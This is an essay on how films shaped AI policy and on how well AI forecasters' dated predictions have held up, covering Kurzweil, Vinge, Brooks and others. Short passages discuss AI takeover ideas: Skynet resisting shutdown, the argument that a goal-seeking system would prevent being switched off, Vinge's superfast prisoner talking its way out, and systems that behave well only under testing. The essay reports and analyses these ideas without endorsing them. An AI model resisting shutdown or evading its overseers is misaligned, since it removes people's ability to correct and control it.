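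President Reagan signed the *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* on 17 September 1984. The directive describes telecommunications and computer systems as "highly susceptible to interception, unauthorized electronic access" and related threats, and names foreign nations, terrorists and criminals as possible intruders. It gave the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, a leading role in protecting these systems. Congress later took much of that role away because legislators did not want a spy agency overseeing civilian computers.

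Kaplan writes that Reagan's question set off the studies and meetings that led to this directive. A routing note is attached to an early draft, the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). According to the note, dated 7 September 1983, a National Security Council staff member had convened a working group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August and already had a draft from the National Security Agency. The note doesn't mention the film, but it describes the addition of computers as a significant change of scope, which is roughly what one would expect if Reagan's question had an effect. The dates fit Kaplan's account but don't prove it, since officials might have updated a six-year-old policy anyway. The film probably sped up and widened work that specialists already wanted to do.

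*WarGames* had a clearer effect on Congress. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees working on the first federal anti-hacking laws watched clips of the film in their hearings, and that people there described it as a realistic picture of the threat. Those laws led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main American anti-hacking law. The film is about a teenage intruder, but in *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), the House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials complained that the media kept focusing on hackers when the greatest threat came from staff with authorised access.

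Officials also responded to the hacking in *WarGames* but not to its warning about machines. Lasker and Parkes wanted to warn against taking humans out of decisions about nuclear weapons. General James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD, told them over drinks that he agreed, because the Defense Department kept pressing him to do that for the sake of speed. Yet the 1984 directive doesn't mention AI or automated launch. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who partly inspired the film's hero, claims that the government put more people in the loop because of the film, but the directive doesn't support him. Mark Weinberg, an aide who watched the film with the Reagans, denies that films shaped the President's nuclear policy at all. The episode is therefore good evidence that fiction can influence policy on hacking, but very weak evidence that it influenced policy on dangerous machines.

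David Kirby, who studies scientists' work in cinema, uses the phrase "the WarGames effect" for films that frighten people into acting on a problem. He found that scientists often advise on films for that purpose. Advisers on two 1998 asteroid films wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" around the idea of an impact. Such films are partly warnings, so it is sensible to ask the advisers for the evidence.

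Films about AI are not independent of expert predictions. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* describes HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), as one of many fictional versions of what AI researchers were promising at the time. The film-makers had hired Marvin Minsky to get the details right, so HAL was not separate evidence for Minsky's optimism.

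### Hopes, fears and what audiences believe

A machine uprising is only one of the things people have imagined about AI. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, both fictional and non-fictional, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
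| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

A hope in one column can turn into the matching fear in the other when people lose control of the technology. *WarGames* and the *Terminator* films follow the last row closely. In both stories, a military seeking an advantage over its enemies gives a machine control of its weapons, and the machine becomes the threat. *The Matrix* also fits that row, though its simulated world draws partly on the third.

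Cave and Dihal argue that these ideas can influence how people develop, use and regulate the real technology even when they are quite detached from it. The *WarGames* episode is one example. Dihal gives another in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, a 100-page US Navy report that referred to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the fictional rules meant to stop robots from harming people. Dihal found this "slightly terrifying", because the laws are "a storytelling device". In several stories in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), robots cause trouble while obeying the laws.

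It is harder to tell whether films change what the public believes. Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016) asked nearly 400 older adults about robots they remembered from films and other media, and those who remembered more robots were less anxious about them. But the survey didn't measure fear of AI catastrophe, and people who like robots may watch more films about them. A better test would be to randomly assign people to watch *The Terminator* or an unrelated thriller, then ask both groups how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, straight afterwards and again some months later.

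### Arguing from fiction, and against it

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* objects to using such films as evidence. Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, wrote that when he brought up advanced AI, people tended to mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov. They could argue that nobody thinks these stories are true, and that a discussion has to start somewhere.

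Yudkowsky argues that stories are a bad starting point for predictions. Writers choose events because they are exciting, and a plot follows one path without any estimate of how likely it is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already noted in 2002 that people hardly ever see a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, with no warning and no successor. Such an extinction would give a film little plot, but that doesn't affect whether it could happen.

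Another problem is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number or picture one encounters. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65, even though the number was irrelevant to the question. Similarly, someone who starts from *The Terminator* and removes unrealistic parts such as the time travel may still be left with a war against robots.

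The argument can also be put in terms of probability. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a new piece of evidence on the odds that something is true:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if it is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Studios make films about killer machines because people buy tickets. They would have made *The Terminator* whether or not AI was going to be dangerous, so the film's existence is almost no evidence either way. Someone who thought AI catastrophe had a 5 per cent chance before seeing the film should still think so afterwards.

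A danger is no less likely because it sounds like a film. *Malevolent superintelligence?*, a column in the London business newspaper City AM, objects that Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips is "straight out of The Sorcerer's Apprentice, a poem from 1797". In the poem, an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. The age of the story has no bearing on whether software could behave like that. The column also argues that existing AI shows no hint of human-like general intelligence. That argument is about the machines themselves, so evidence can count for or against it.

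The Wire's *Thinking Intelligently About Machine Intelligence* similarly calls fear of a machine takeover crude and points to *2001*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. It also compares people who predict human-level AI to a doomsday cult that sets a new date whenever the old one passes. The comparison is a serious objection because anyone can check the dates, but the list of films adds nothing to it. Some of the legislators who heard Reagan retell the plot of *WarGames* found it funny, but the part he asked about was true.

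### The films and present-day warnings

Skynet's self-awareness and its decision to exterminate people are the parts of the Terminator story least related to what worries researchers. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, wrote in 2014 that the main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner without being conscious, and Bostrom's paperclip machine isn't hostile, though City AM describes it that way.

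One scene in *Terminator 2* has aged better. Skynet attacks when its operators try to switch it off, and resistance to shutdown is a central worry in present-day writing about AI risk. The usual explanation is more plausible than the film's and doesn't require panic or self-awareness. A system pursuing almost any goal will fail if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that.

Of these films, *WarGames* most resembles the warnings about AI. Its computer pursues the goal it was given in a situation its designers didn't foresee, after they have removed the people who could have refused to launch missiles. *The Matrix* is the least similar, since nobody serious expects machines to farm humans for electricity.

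The films also leave out many of the dangers in present-day warnings, such as people using AI to design a disease, systems that behave well in tests and differently afterwards, and a slow handover of decisions that nobody can later reverse. None of these gives an audience a visible enemy or a war that the heroes might win. The plots can also be implausible, since a machine far cleverer than any human would be unlikely to rely on a single robot to kill one person, as in The Terminator.

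The one-sentence 2023 statement on AI extinction risk did not describe how AI might cause extinction, so readers had to supply their own scenario. Skynet was probably the easiest one for many to picture.

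## Individual forecasters checked against their dates

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction about minds greater than our own. Unlike the makers of *The Terminator*, he also seriously predicted when such minds would arrive. A few other people did the same. Lists of failed AI predictions tend to give each of them a single sentence, which often leaves out how they arrived at the date and how much room for error they allowed. Either detail can change whether a prediction should be counted as a failure.

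### Dates from the price of computers

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how much computing a program would need to detect edges and movement as well as the retina does. He scaled this up to the whole brain and got about ten trillion calculations a second. He then extrapolated the long fall in the price of computing and predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. His forecast for robots had a deadline of 2038: "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years."

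Both of Moravec's hardware dates were, if anything, too late. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a cluster of Apple computers for roughly $5 million that performed about ten trillion arithmetic operations a second. By 2017 a home computer could do as much with a graphics card costing about $700. Moravec was counting a slightly different kind of operation, but the two are close enough for this comparison. Neither machine was intelligent, because nobody yet knew how to write the software. Moravec was right about the price of computing, but it turned out to be a poor guide to progress in robotics, and his forecast about robots is still open.

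Moravec had seen a similar gap before. Muehlhauser notes that in the same book, Moravec recalled that John McCarthy hoped to have a fully intelligent machine within ten years when he started AI research at Stanford in 1963, and that this had seemed plausible at the time.

People also disagreed about how powerful the brain is. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described a workshop held the year before, where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. One minority thought that the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand. Another thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. The effect on the date is smaller than those numbers suggest, because computing power grows by doubling:

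waiting time = doubling time × log₂(power needed ÷ power available)

If power doubles every 18 months, a factor of a thousand takes about ten doublings, or 15 years, and a factor of ten billion takes about 33 doublings, or 50 years. Computers would match the brain in 2007 or in 2042. Misjudging the brain's power by a factor of ten million therefore changes the date by only 35 years, provided the doubling continues. Vinge wasn't sure it would. If the higher estimate of the brain's power was right, he thought hardware progress might start to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex machines.

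### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge's first published statement of the idea gave no date beyond "soon", so it cannot be checked. "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own," he wrote in *Omni* in January 1983, in a passage that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints under *Singularity*. He predicted that human history would then reach "a kind of singularity", a transition that people beforehand could not see past.

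Vinge was more definite at a NASA symposium in March 1993. The abstract of his essay begins, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence," and adds that the human era will end soon after. He based the date largely on the steady progress of hardware. He also mentioned the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. To keep his own deadline from moving, Vinge named the years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

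Some readers have overlooked the second sentence. The *Vernor Vinge* entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of predictions, gives 2023 as the predicted arrival, marks the case closed and calls the forecast incorrect, without mentioning 2030. *Deep Dive The Coming Technological Singularity* (2023), which says many of Vinge's points still resonate, also gives his date as about 2023.

Vinge's score depends on which of his statements is used. In the abstract he wrote a flat "we will" with a deadline of 2023, which gets the worst possible Brier score of 1. His window can't be scored until the end of 2030. If "surprised" means a chance of about one in ten, the penalty will be 0.81 if nothing superhuman has arrived by then, and 0.01 if it has. The window is the fairer basis, since Vinge wrote that sentence to pin the date down. But he also wrote the abstract, which leaves out the essay's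 doubts, so he had little reason to complain about people who quoted it.

People may still disagree in 2031 about whether the event Vinge predicted has happened. He allowed four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, improvements to the human brain, and links between people and computers so close that the users "may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent". He thought that in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. Someone who interprets the last route loosely could claim that his prediction has already come true.

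Some of Moravec's smaller predictions have held up. He wrote that critics of machine intelligence would get favorable press for a while, as they did around 2001, when *American Heritage* called thinking computers "far off". He also expected the software to involve "lots of false starts", so intelligent machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If his estimate of the brain's computing power is about right, that is what has happened so far.

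Vinge's claims about the consequences of superhuman intelligence are still untested, and his dates of 2023 and 2030 have no bearing on whether they are right. He argued that governments couldn't prevent superhuman intelligence, because any country that banned it would leave it to a rival. He also didn't think people could safely confine it. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers and eventually persuades them to let him out. He considered human extinction possible, and thought other outcomes might be more frightening.

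### Kurzweil's marks

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on machines that recognise speech and printed text, made far more predictions than Vinge or Moravec. He, too, predicts by extending trends. He calls the general pattern the "law of accelerating returns" and traces the price of computation back to the US census of 1890, which clerks tabulated by machine.

In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he wrote in the 1980s and published in 1990, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998. Deep Blue did it in 1997. This is one of the field's clearest successes, and Simon and Newell had missed by thirty years with the same kind of forecast. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) also takes credit for predicting that decentralised communications would sweep away the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but very few people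 had used the web by then, so the cause he gave is doubtful.

Ray Kurzweil's best-known dates haven't arrived. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029. He kept that date in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and predicted that the Singularity, a merger of human and machine intelligence, would come in 2045. The 1999 book also lists many smaller predictions for 2009 and 2019, which readers can check.

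Kurzweil marked the 2009 list himself. He judged 115 of the 147 predictions entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups together give the 86 per cent success rate that he and his admirers quote. Luu notes in *Futurist predictions* that people often repeat the figure, among them the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis.

For *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) split the same material into 172 statements and asked other people to assess them. Each volunteer was given the statements in a different random order and asked to assess as many as they could. They rated each prediction on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", counting it as true if it had come true by 2011. Nine volunteers produced 531 assessments. Armstrong later ran a similar exercise for the 2019 predictions, in which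 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements. Slashdot reported the results.

| Verdict | 2009 list, Kurzweil | 2009 list, nine volunteers | 2019 list, 34 volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ("entirely correct") | 78% | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true ("essentially correct") | 8% | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | – | 11% | 10% |
| Partly correct | 12% | – | – |
| Weakly false | – | 14% | 15% |
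| False ("wrong") | 2% | 32% | 52% |

Kurzweil rated 86 per cent of his predictions for 2009 correct or essentially correct, while the volunteers' figure was 42 per cent. The difference comes mostly from how generously one reads the words. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this as true because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. Lateness explains little of the gap. Only 12 predictions were in his "essentially correct" category, for those he thought were only a few years off, and the volunteers also allowed two extra years. Kurzweil had also predicted telephones that translate speech. None were on sale in June 2009, but by December there were popular phone apps that did it, so he seems to deserve credit for that prediction.

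IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) makes the same complaint about a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said "By 2010 computers will disappear". He could defend this by pointing to tiny chips inside everyday objects, but probably few people in the audience took him to mean that offices would still be full of laptops.

The volunteers' assessments also have weaknesses. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, the organisers recruited on the forum Less Wrong and on a Reddit page about the future, and only nine of the 18 volunteers marked any statements. One of the nine marked all 172 and so supplied about a third of the assessments, although averaging by volunteer changed the results by only about one percentage point. A separate group, which did not mark the statements in random order, was harsher, rating 57 per cent of them false or weakly false.

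Armstrong and colleagues thought Kurzweil's 42 per cent was impressive because many of his predictions were quite specific. One was that people would harvest spare computing power on the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. Their view seems reasonable for ten-year forecasts, but it is hard to say how impressive the score is because nobody marked a rival's predictions in the same way. Kurzweil had given himself 86 per cent, which they took as a sign that he wasn't learning much from his mistakes, so they advised readers to trust his trend lines more than his judgement. They trusted the lines only for computing. Kurzweil also applied his law to biological evolution, where a different meteor strike could easily have moved the dates by millions of years.

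The 2019 list did much worse, and its predictions about virtual reality did worst. Five statements were rated false by every volunteer who judged them, and all five concerned simulated presence or touch. One said that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images of the other person, projected into the eye. Another said that people would often prefer a simulated encounter even when their partner was nearby. The technology for the first may still arrive, but the second is a claim about what people want, and better headsets might never make it true. The volunteers gave their highest marks to predictions that an underclass would still be an issue and that privacy would remain a political problem despite strong encryption.

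Some of Kurzweil's readers suspect that he is right about the technology but roughly ten years early. Grading his predictions for 2019 again in 2029 would test this, though it would need some care because a prediction can come true for the wrong reason. For example, he predicted that most teaching and most meetings would be held remotely, which was false in 2019 but arguably true in 2020 because of the pandemic.

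### Warwick and de Garis on machine takeover

Moravec and Kurzweil mostly welcomed what they predicted, but two other academics gave the press darker accounts of the future. One of them, Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, published *March of the Machines* in 1997. It describes life in 2050, when machines cleverer than people have taken charge and keep humans for their labour. Warwick presented this as a serious possibility but gave no probability. By the definitions used for the other forecasts, it is a scenario with a date attached, and nobody can check it yet.

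Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who tried to build artificial brains in Japan, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that humanity would split over whether to build godlike machines, which he called "artilects". He expected the two sides to fight a war that would kill billions of people before the end of the century. His forecast can't be checked within the lifetime of most of the book's readers.

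De Garis made one forecast with a short deadline. In the mid-1990s he published a paper on his own project whose title promised "a Billion Neuron Artificial Brain by 2001". In 2001 the computer built for the project could handle about 75 million very simple simulated neurons, roughly a thirteenth of the goal, and it never ran the robot kitten he had planned for it. This miss is little evidence about whether there will be a war over AI, but it is a good reason not to rely on his sense of how fast the technology moves.

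### Yudkowsky's early dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky is now among the most pessimistic writers on AI, but in the late 1990s he wanted to build a superhuman machine as fast as possible because he feared nanotechnology more. In a 1999 essay he described a graph of the smallest objects that people could manipulate, which as he remembered it reached the scale of atoms in about 2035. He set the graph aside because laboratories had since learned to move single atoms. His own guess was "no later than 2010," about 25 years earlier than the graph's date.

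In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed to finish a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. These were deadlines for building it before nanotechnology destroyed the world. Critics sometimes quote them as forecasts, but he wrote that "this is not the most likely date". Elsewhere in 1999 he called 2020 the most realistic estimate for AI and expected a war with nanotechnology before 2015. In 2001 the institute he had co-founded to build the AI forecast that its system would pass human level "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010", but called this only a guess that depended on funding.

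The nanotechnology forecast and the 2001 AI forecast both failed. The nanotechnology forecast was wrong about more than timing, since nobody has built the kind of molecular machinery the forecaster had in mind and there is no sign that anyone soon will.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) brought these old texts back into discussion. Yudkowsky had just written that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who also takes the risk seriously, worried that newcomers were adopting this estimate because of who had made it. He listed six examples of what he saw as overconfidence, which he acknowledged were "cherry-picked". The two early forecasts were the clearest examples.

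A more recent example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In Yudkowsky's typical scenario, a small team with "a brain in a box in a basement" would build a program that rewrote its own code and soon took over the world. When Hanson pressed him, he said it was at least plausible that economic output could then grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week. Garfinkel thought such an extreme claim needed much stronger arguments than Yudkowsky gave. He also pointed out that AI progress since the debate had depended on huge amounts of computing power and data, as Hanson's side had suggested. That is still true, and the leading systems come from very large companies with very large data centres.

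The replies were sharp. One commenter compared the 1999 essay to a school essay on communism. Yudkowsky was barely 20 when he wrote it, and his website asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name. The same commenter argued that the 2008 position was roughly correct and therefore not a mistake. Another wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that most people with spotless records have never made a big claim.

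Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't properly defended his advice on how far to trust Yudkowsky, and that he should have explained how he chose his examples. He would also have reworded what he wrote about sudden leaps in AI, and might have dropped one of the six examples. But he still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He argued that very few people decide at 20 that a new technology will soon kill everyone and then found an organisation to deal with it, and that Yudkowsky's early prediction looks a lot like his present one. He replied to the second critic that having important ideas and giving reliable probabilities are separate skills, and that readers who already take AI risk seriously still need to know whether the chance of disaster is 5 per cent or 99.

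Garfinkel is right about that, and disowning a failed forecast doesn't remove it from an author's record. But the critics are also right that six chosen examples can't establish how often someone is wrong. The volunteers who graded Kurzweil's predictions worked from a complete list, but nobody in this exchange compiled one for Yudkowsky. Such a list would also have to include his early insistence that AI would become a serious danger, when very few people agreed.

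Garfinkel also said that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken the misses into account. That is a little unfair, because in a 2021 dialogue Yudkowsky brought up his own 1999 dates and called his younger self "plainly and simply wrong". He now considers naming particular years a harmful mental habit. This may be sensible, given how his early dates turned out, but it also means that nobody can check his timing anymore.

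### Legg's probabilities

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, was one of the few in this group to give a full set of probabilities. In a 2011 interview he put the chance of human-level AI at 10 per cent by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. At the end of that year he wrote on his blog that his forecast was unchanged: "a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025". The mode is the most likely year, and the mean is later because a log-normal distribution is a lopsided bell curve, here with a long tail of late dates.

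The first of Legg's three dates has passed. Human-level AI did not exist by the end of 2018, so his 10 per cent forecast gets a penalty of only 0.01. The date people quote is 2028, for which he gave even odds. A 50 per cent forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, so that forecast alone can't show whether he did better than someone tossing a coin. It is remarkable because even odds by 2028 sounded eccentric to most AI researchers in 2011, though they sound fairly ordinary in late 2026.

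In the same blog post, Legg made a firmer prediction that an impressive "proto-AGI" would appear within eight years. He meant one system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. No such system existed by the deadline at the end of 2019. DeepMind's own Gato appeared in May 2022 and could chat, describe pictures, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it still lacked hearing. The capability arrived two or three years late, more or less as he had described it.

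### Dreyfus and the limits of 1960s methods

Sceptics make predictions too, though people collect them less often. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND in 1965, when Simon and Newell's ten-year deadline still had two years to run. He saw AI research repeat a cycle in which an early success led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He explained that the difficulties arose because programs following explicit rules could not use context to resolve ambiguity in language, as people do, or recognise objects, which people do without knowing how.

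Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's predictions "astoundingly prescient", but it bothers them that a sensible reader in 1965 would have had little reason to believe him. He had no background in computing, was rude about the people who did, and contradicted nearly all of them. Muehlhauser, who considers Dreyfus the most substantive of the early critics, guesses that he would have found him persuasive at the time but admits he can't be confident.

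Dreyfus's record on chess was mixed. He made fun of a program that had lost to a ten-year-old, and he was right that a computer champion was still a long way off. But in 1967 he lost to a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he taught. He protested that he had only been describing the programs of 1965. That is a fair defence of his chess remarks but a much weaker one of the whole paper, in which he also made broader claims. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" for computers, that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run researchers would have to think of "non-digital automata".

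That last claim was about capability and set no date, and it failed. By 2014, Armstrong and colleagues could point to digital computers that beat everyone at chess, translated most texts well enough to follow, and won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, which depends on puns and hints. Dreyfus would have been right if he had limited his claim to the methods of his day. The systems that now handle ambiguous language learn from examples rather than following rules that a programmer wrote, which gives his diagnosis some support, but they run on ordinary digital chips.

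### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, who had predicted "flurries of great expectations" in 1988, published a long table of dated predictions on 1 January 2018. He promised to mark it every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday, a level of checking few forecasters have accepted. The table covers self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He gave events a "no earlier than" date, a "by" date or the label "not in my lifetime".

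In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well" and that he had been slightly too optimistic overall, although many people thought him a pessimist in 2018. In the latest edition, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published that summer, Brooks (2026) settled seven more predictions, some up to 18 months early, and counted 19 still open.

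The seven show how much the form of a prediction matters. Six were "no earlier than" forecasts for 2027 or 2028, and Brooks marked all six as correct. He predicted, for example, that electric cars would not make up 30 per cent of American car sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was under 8.5 per cent. He also predicted that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. The seventh prediction, that tourists would be flying to the edge of space more than once a week *by* 2026, was wrong. A "no earlier than" forecast is right however long after the date the event happens, or if it never happens, so a cautious person can make many correct ones. They were still worth making in 2018, when companies were promising several of these things within a few years.

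Brooks also marked himself generously on the biggest development of the period. He had predicted that a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers on it. He counts this as a hit because of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The date fits, and the key paper had already come out in 2017. But large language models are a form of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, so the prediction seems at least half wrong. He admits that he had no idea the next big thing would be language models.

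He had also expected that by 2025 companies would be selling a conversational agent that remembered long-term context and didn't fall into obvious patterns. He marks this forecast as too optimistic because chatbots still lack proper memory, but a more lenient judge might have counted it as correct, since by 2025 some chatbots kept notes from one conversation to the next.

Brooks's forecast about driverless taxis is the hardest to judge. In 2018 he wrote that before 2032 no such service in a major American city would let passengers choose where to get in and out, even within a restricted area. Waymo, Google's sister company, has offered roughly that for some time, and had cars in five major cities in 2025. On an ordinary reading, he was too pessimistic by several years. Brooks puts such cases in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", and argues that Waymo's cars aren't really driverless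 because remote staff can step in when a car has trouble. In December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, so many Waymo cars sent requests for human confirmation at once that they blocked junctions.

He has a point about the technology. But he also predicted that such services would not reach 50 big cities before 2028, and for that prediction he agreed to count cars with remote helpers because, he said, the world had changed. The relaxed rule doesn't threaten that prediction, since Waymo was only aiming for ten cities in 2026. The same rule would make his 2032 prediction a clear miss. He should probably use one rule for both.

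His record is strongest on robots that have to deal with the physical world. He predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that can get around almost any American home, including stairs and clutter, before 2026, and by his account nobody has yet. Robot hands have improved very slowly. Most of his remaining predictions also concern physical robots, including one as attentive and faithful as a dog, which he doesn't expect before 2048. Apart from the conversational agent, the 2018 table has very little about what software might do without a body, so a reader who relied on it would have had almost no warning of ChatGPT.

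## Collections of arrival-date predictions

Brooks, Kurzweil and Vinge had their predictions scored because they were well known and willing to name dates, so their records are a poor guide to how everyone else has predicted human-level AI. A familiar joke about predictions in general is that human-level AI is always twenty years away. The usual explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's work sound important, but far enough away that the researcher will have retired before anyone can check the date.

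Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the joke on a collection of 257 predictions about AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature back to 1950 to compile it for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Many of the predictions had no date, such as the argument that computers can't think because they don't have bodies. Only 95 gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive.

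### Turning statements into years

Hardly any of the 95 predictions gave a year with a probability attached, so Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year. For a range, he took the midpoint, so Good's 1970 guess of 1994, plus or minus ten years, would become 1994. If someone gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he used that year. For a survey, he used the median expert's answer. He left the dates unchanged for predictions of superintelligence and of AI slightly below human level, because there were few of either and about the same number of each.

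Some phrases can be read in two ways. A person who said in 2000 that AI would come "within thirty years" might have meant 2030, or any time between 2000 and 2030, a range whose midpoint is 2015. Armstrong (2012), in *AI timeline predictions*, a blog post on the same data, called some of these choices of interpretation "somewhat arbitrary".

Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, the most common range. This partly supports the joke that such AI is always about twenty years away, but nearly two thirds of the predictions fell outside that range. Twelve were more than 75 years ahead, and experts often differed by fifty years. The midpoint rule may also account for part of the peak, since it treats "within forty years" as a range and converts it to twenty.

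Armstrong and Sotala expected poor predictions before they looked at the data. People get good at a judgement when they make it often and soon find out whether they were right, but someone who predicts the arrival of human-level AI does it a few times at most and finds out decades later, if at all. Prediction is also harder when the remaining work requires mostly new ideas rather than effort. Project managers can often estimate how long a known job will take, but mathematicians seldom tried to say when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. Many people who extrapolated computing power to a date for AI assumed, without arguing for it, that no new ideas were necessary. Such extrapolations can go wrong, as Moravec's hardware-based dates did.

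### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging finding was that experts did no better than non-experts. The two groups' predictions looked almost the same. About 34 per cent of the 62 expert predictions put AI's arrival 16 to 25 years away, as did about 39 per cent of the 33 non-expert predictions. If the finding were right, an AI researcher's predicted date would deserve no more attention than a journalist's.

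Katja Grace's *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) showed that the comparison came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace noticed that Armstrong and Sotala's published data had no column recording who was an expert. It did have columns for how each person had arrived at a prediction, such as a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". That last label seems to have covered both experts who gave a date on intuition alone and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. Of the 95 predictions, exactly 62 had this label and 33 did not, which matches Armstrong and Sotala's counts of experts and non-experts.

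So an AI researcher who gave reasons for a date was counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who had asked some researchers was counted as an expert. Brad Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, was labelled an expert, and Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, was labelled a non-expert. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks each appeared in both groups, because the collection had several predictions from each of them and they didn't always give reasons. Given this overlap, it is not very surprising that the two groups agreed. Grace thought these double entries affected only a little over a tenth of the data, and that many of the labels happened to be right anyway. But the comparison was too muddled to support a conclusion about experts.

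Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted this and explained that, after he coded the data, there was a misunderstanding about what the labels meant. He argued that the broader case for doubting experts still holds, because they disagree widely, many of their past predictions have failed, and psychological research suggests that expertise is hard to acquire in this task. The disagreement seems the best of these reasons, because if two experts name years half a century apart, at least one of them must be off by 25 years or more.

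Doubting the experts isn't a reason to expect human-level AI later, though. A commenter on Armstrong's blog post pointed out that people who stop trusting experts usually fall back on their own guess, which is no better, and that they should instead widen the range of dates in both directions. The paper recommended much greater uncertainty about any arrival date, and the error doesn't affect that advice.

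Armstrong supplied a corrected breakdown for Grace's post, dividing the predictors into people working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. The last column below comes from the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the same collection by AI Impacts, the research project Grace was writing for.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median year, predictions since 2000 |
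|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

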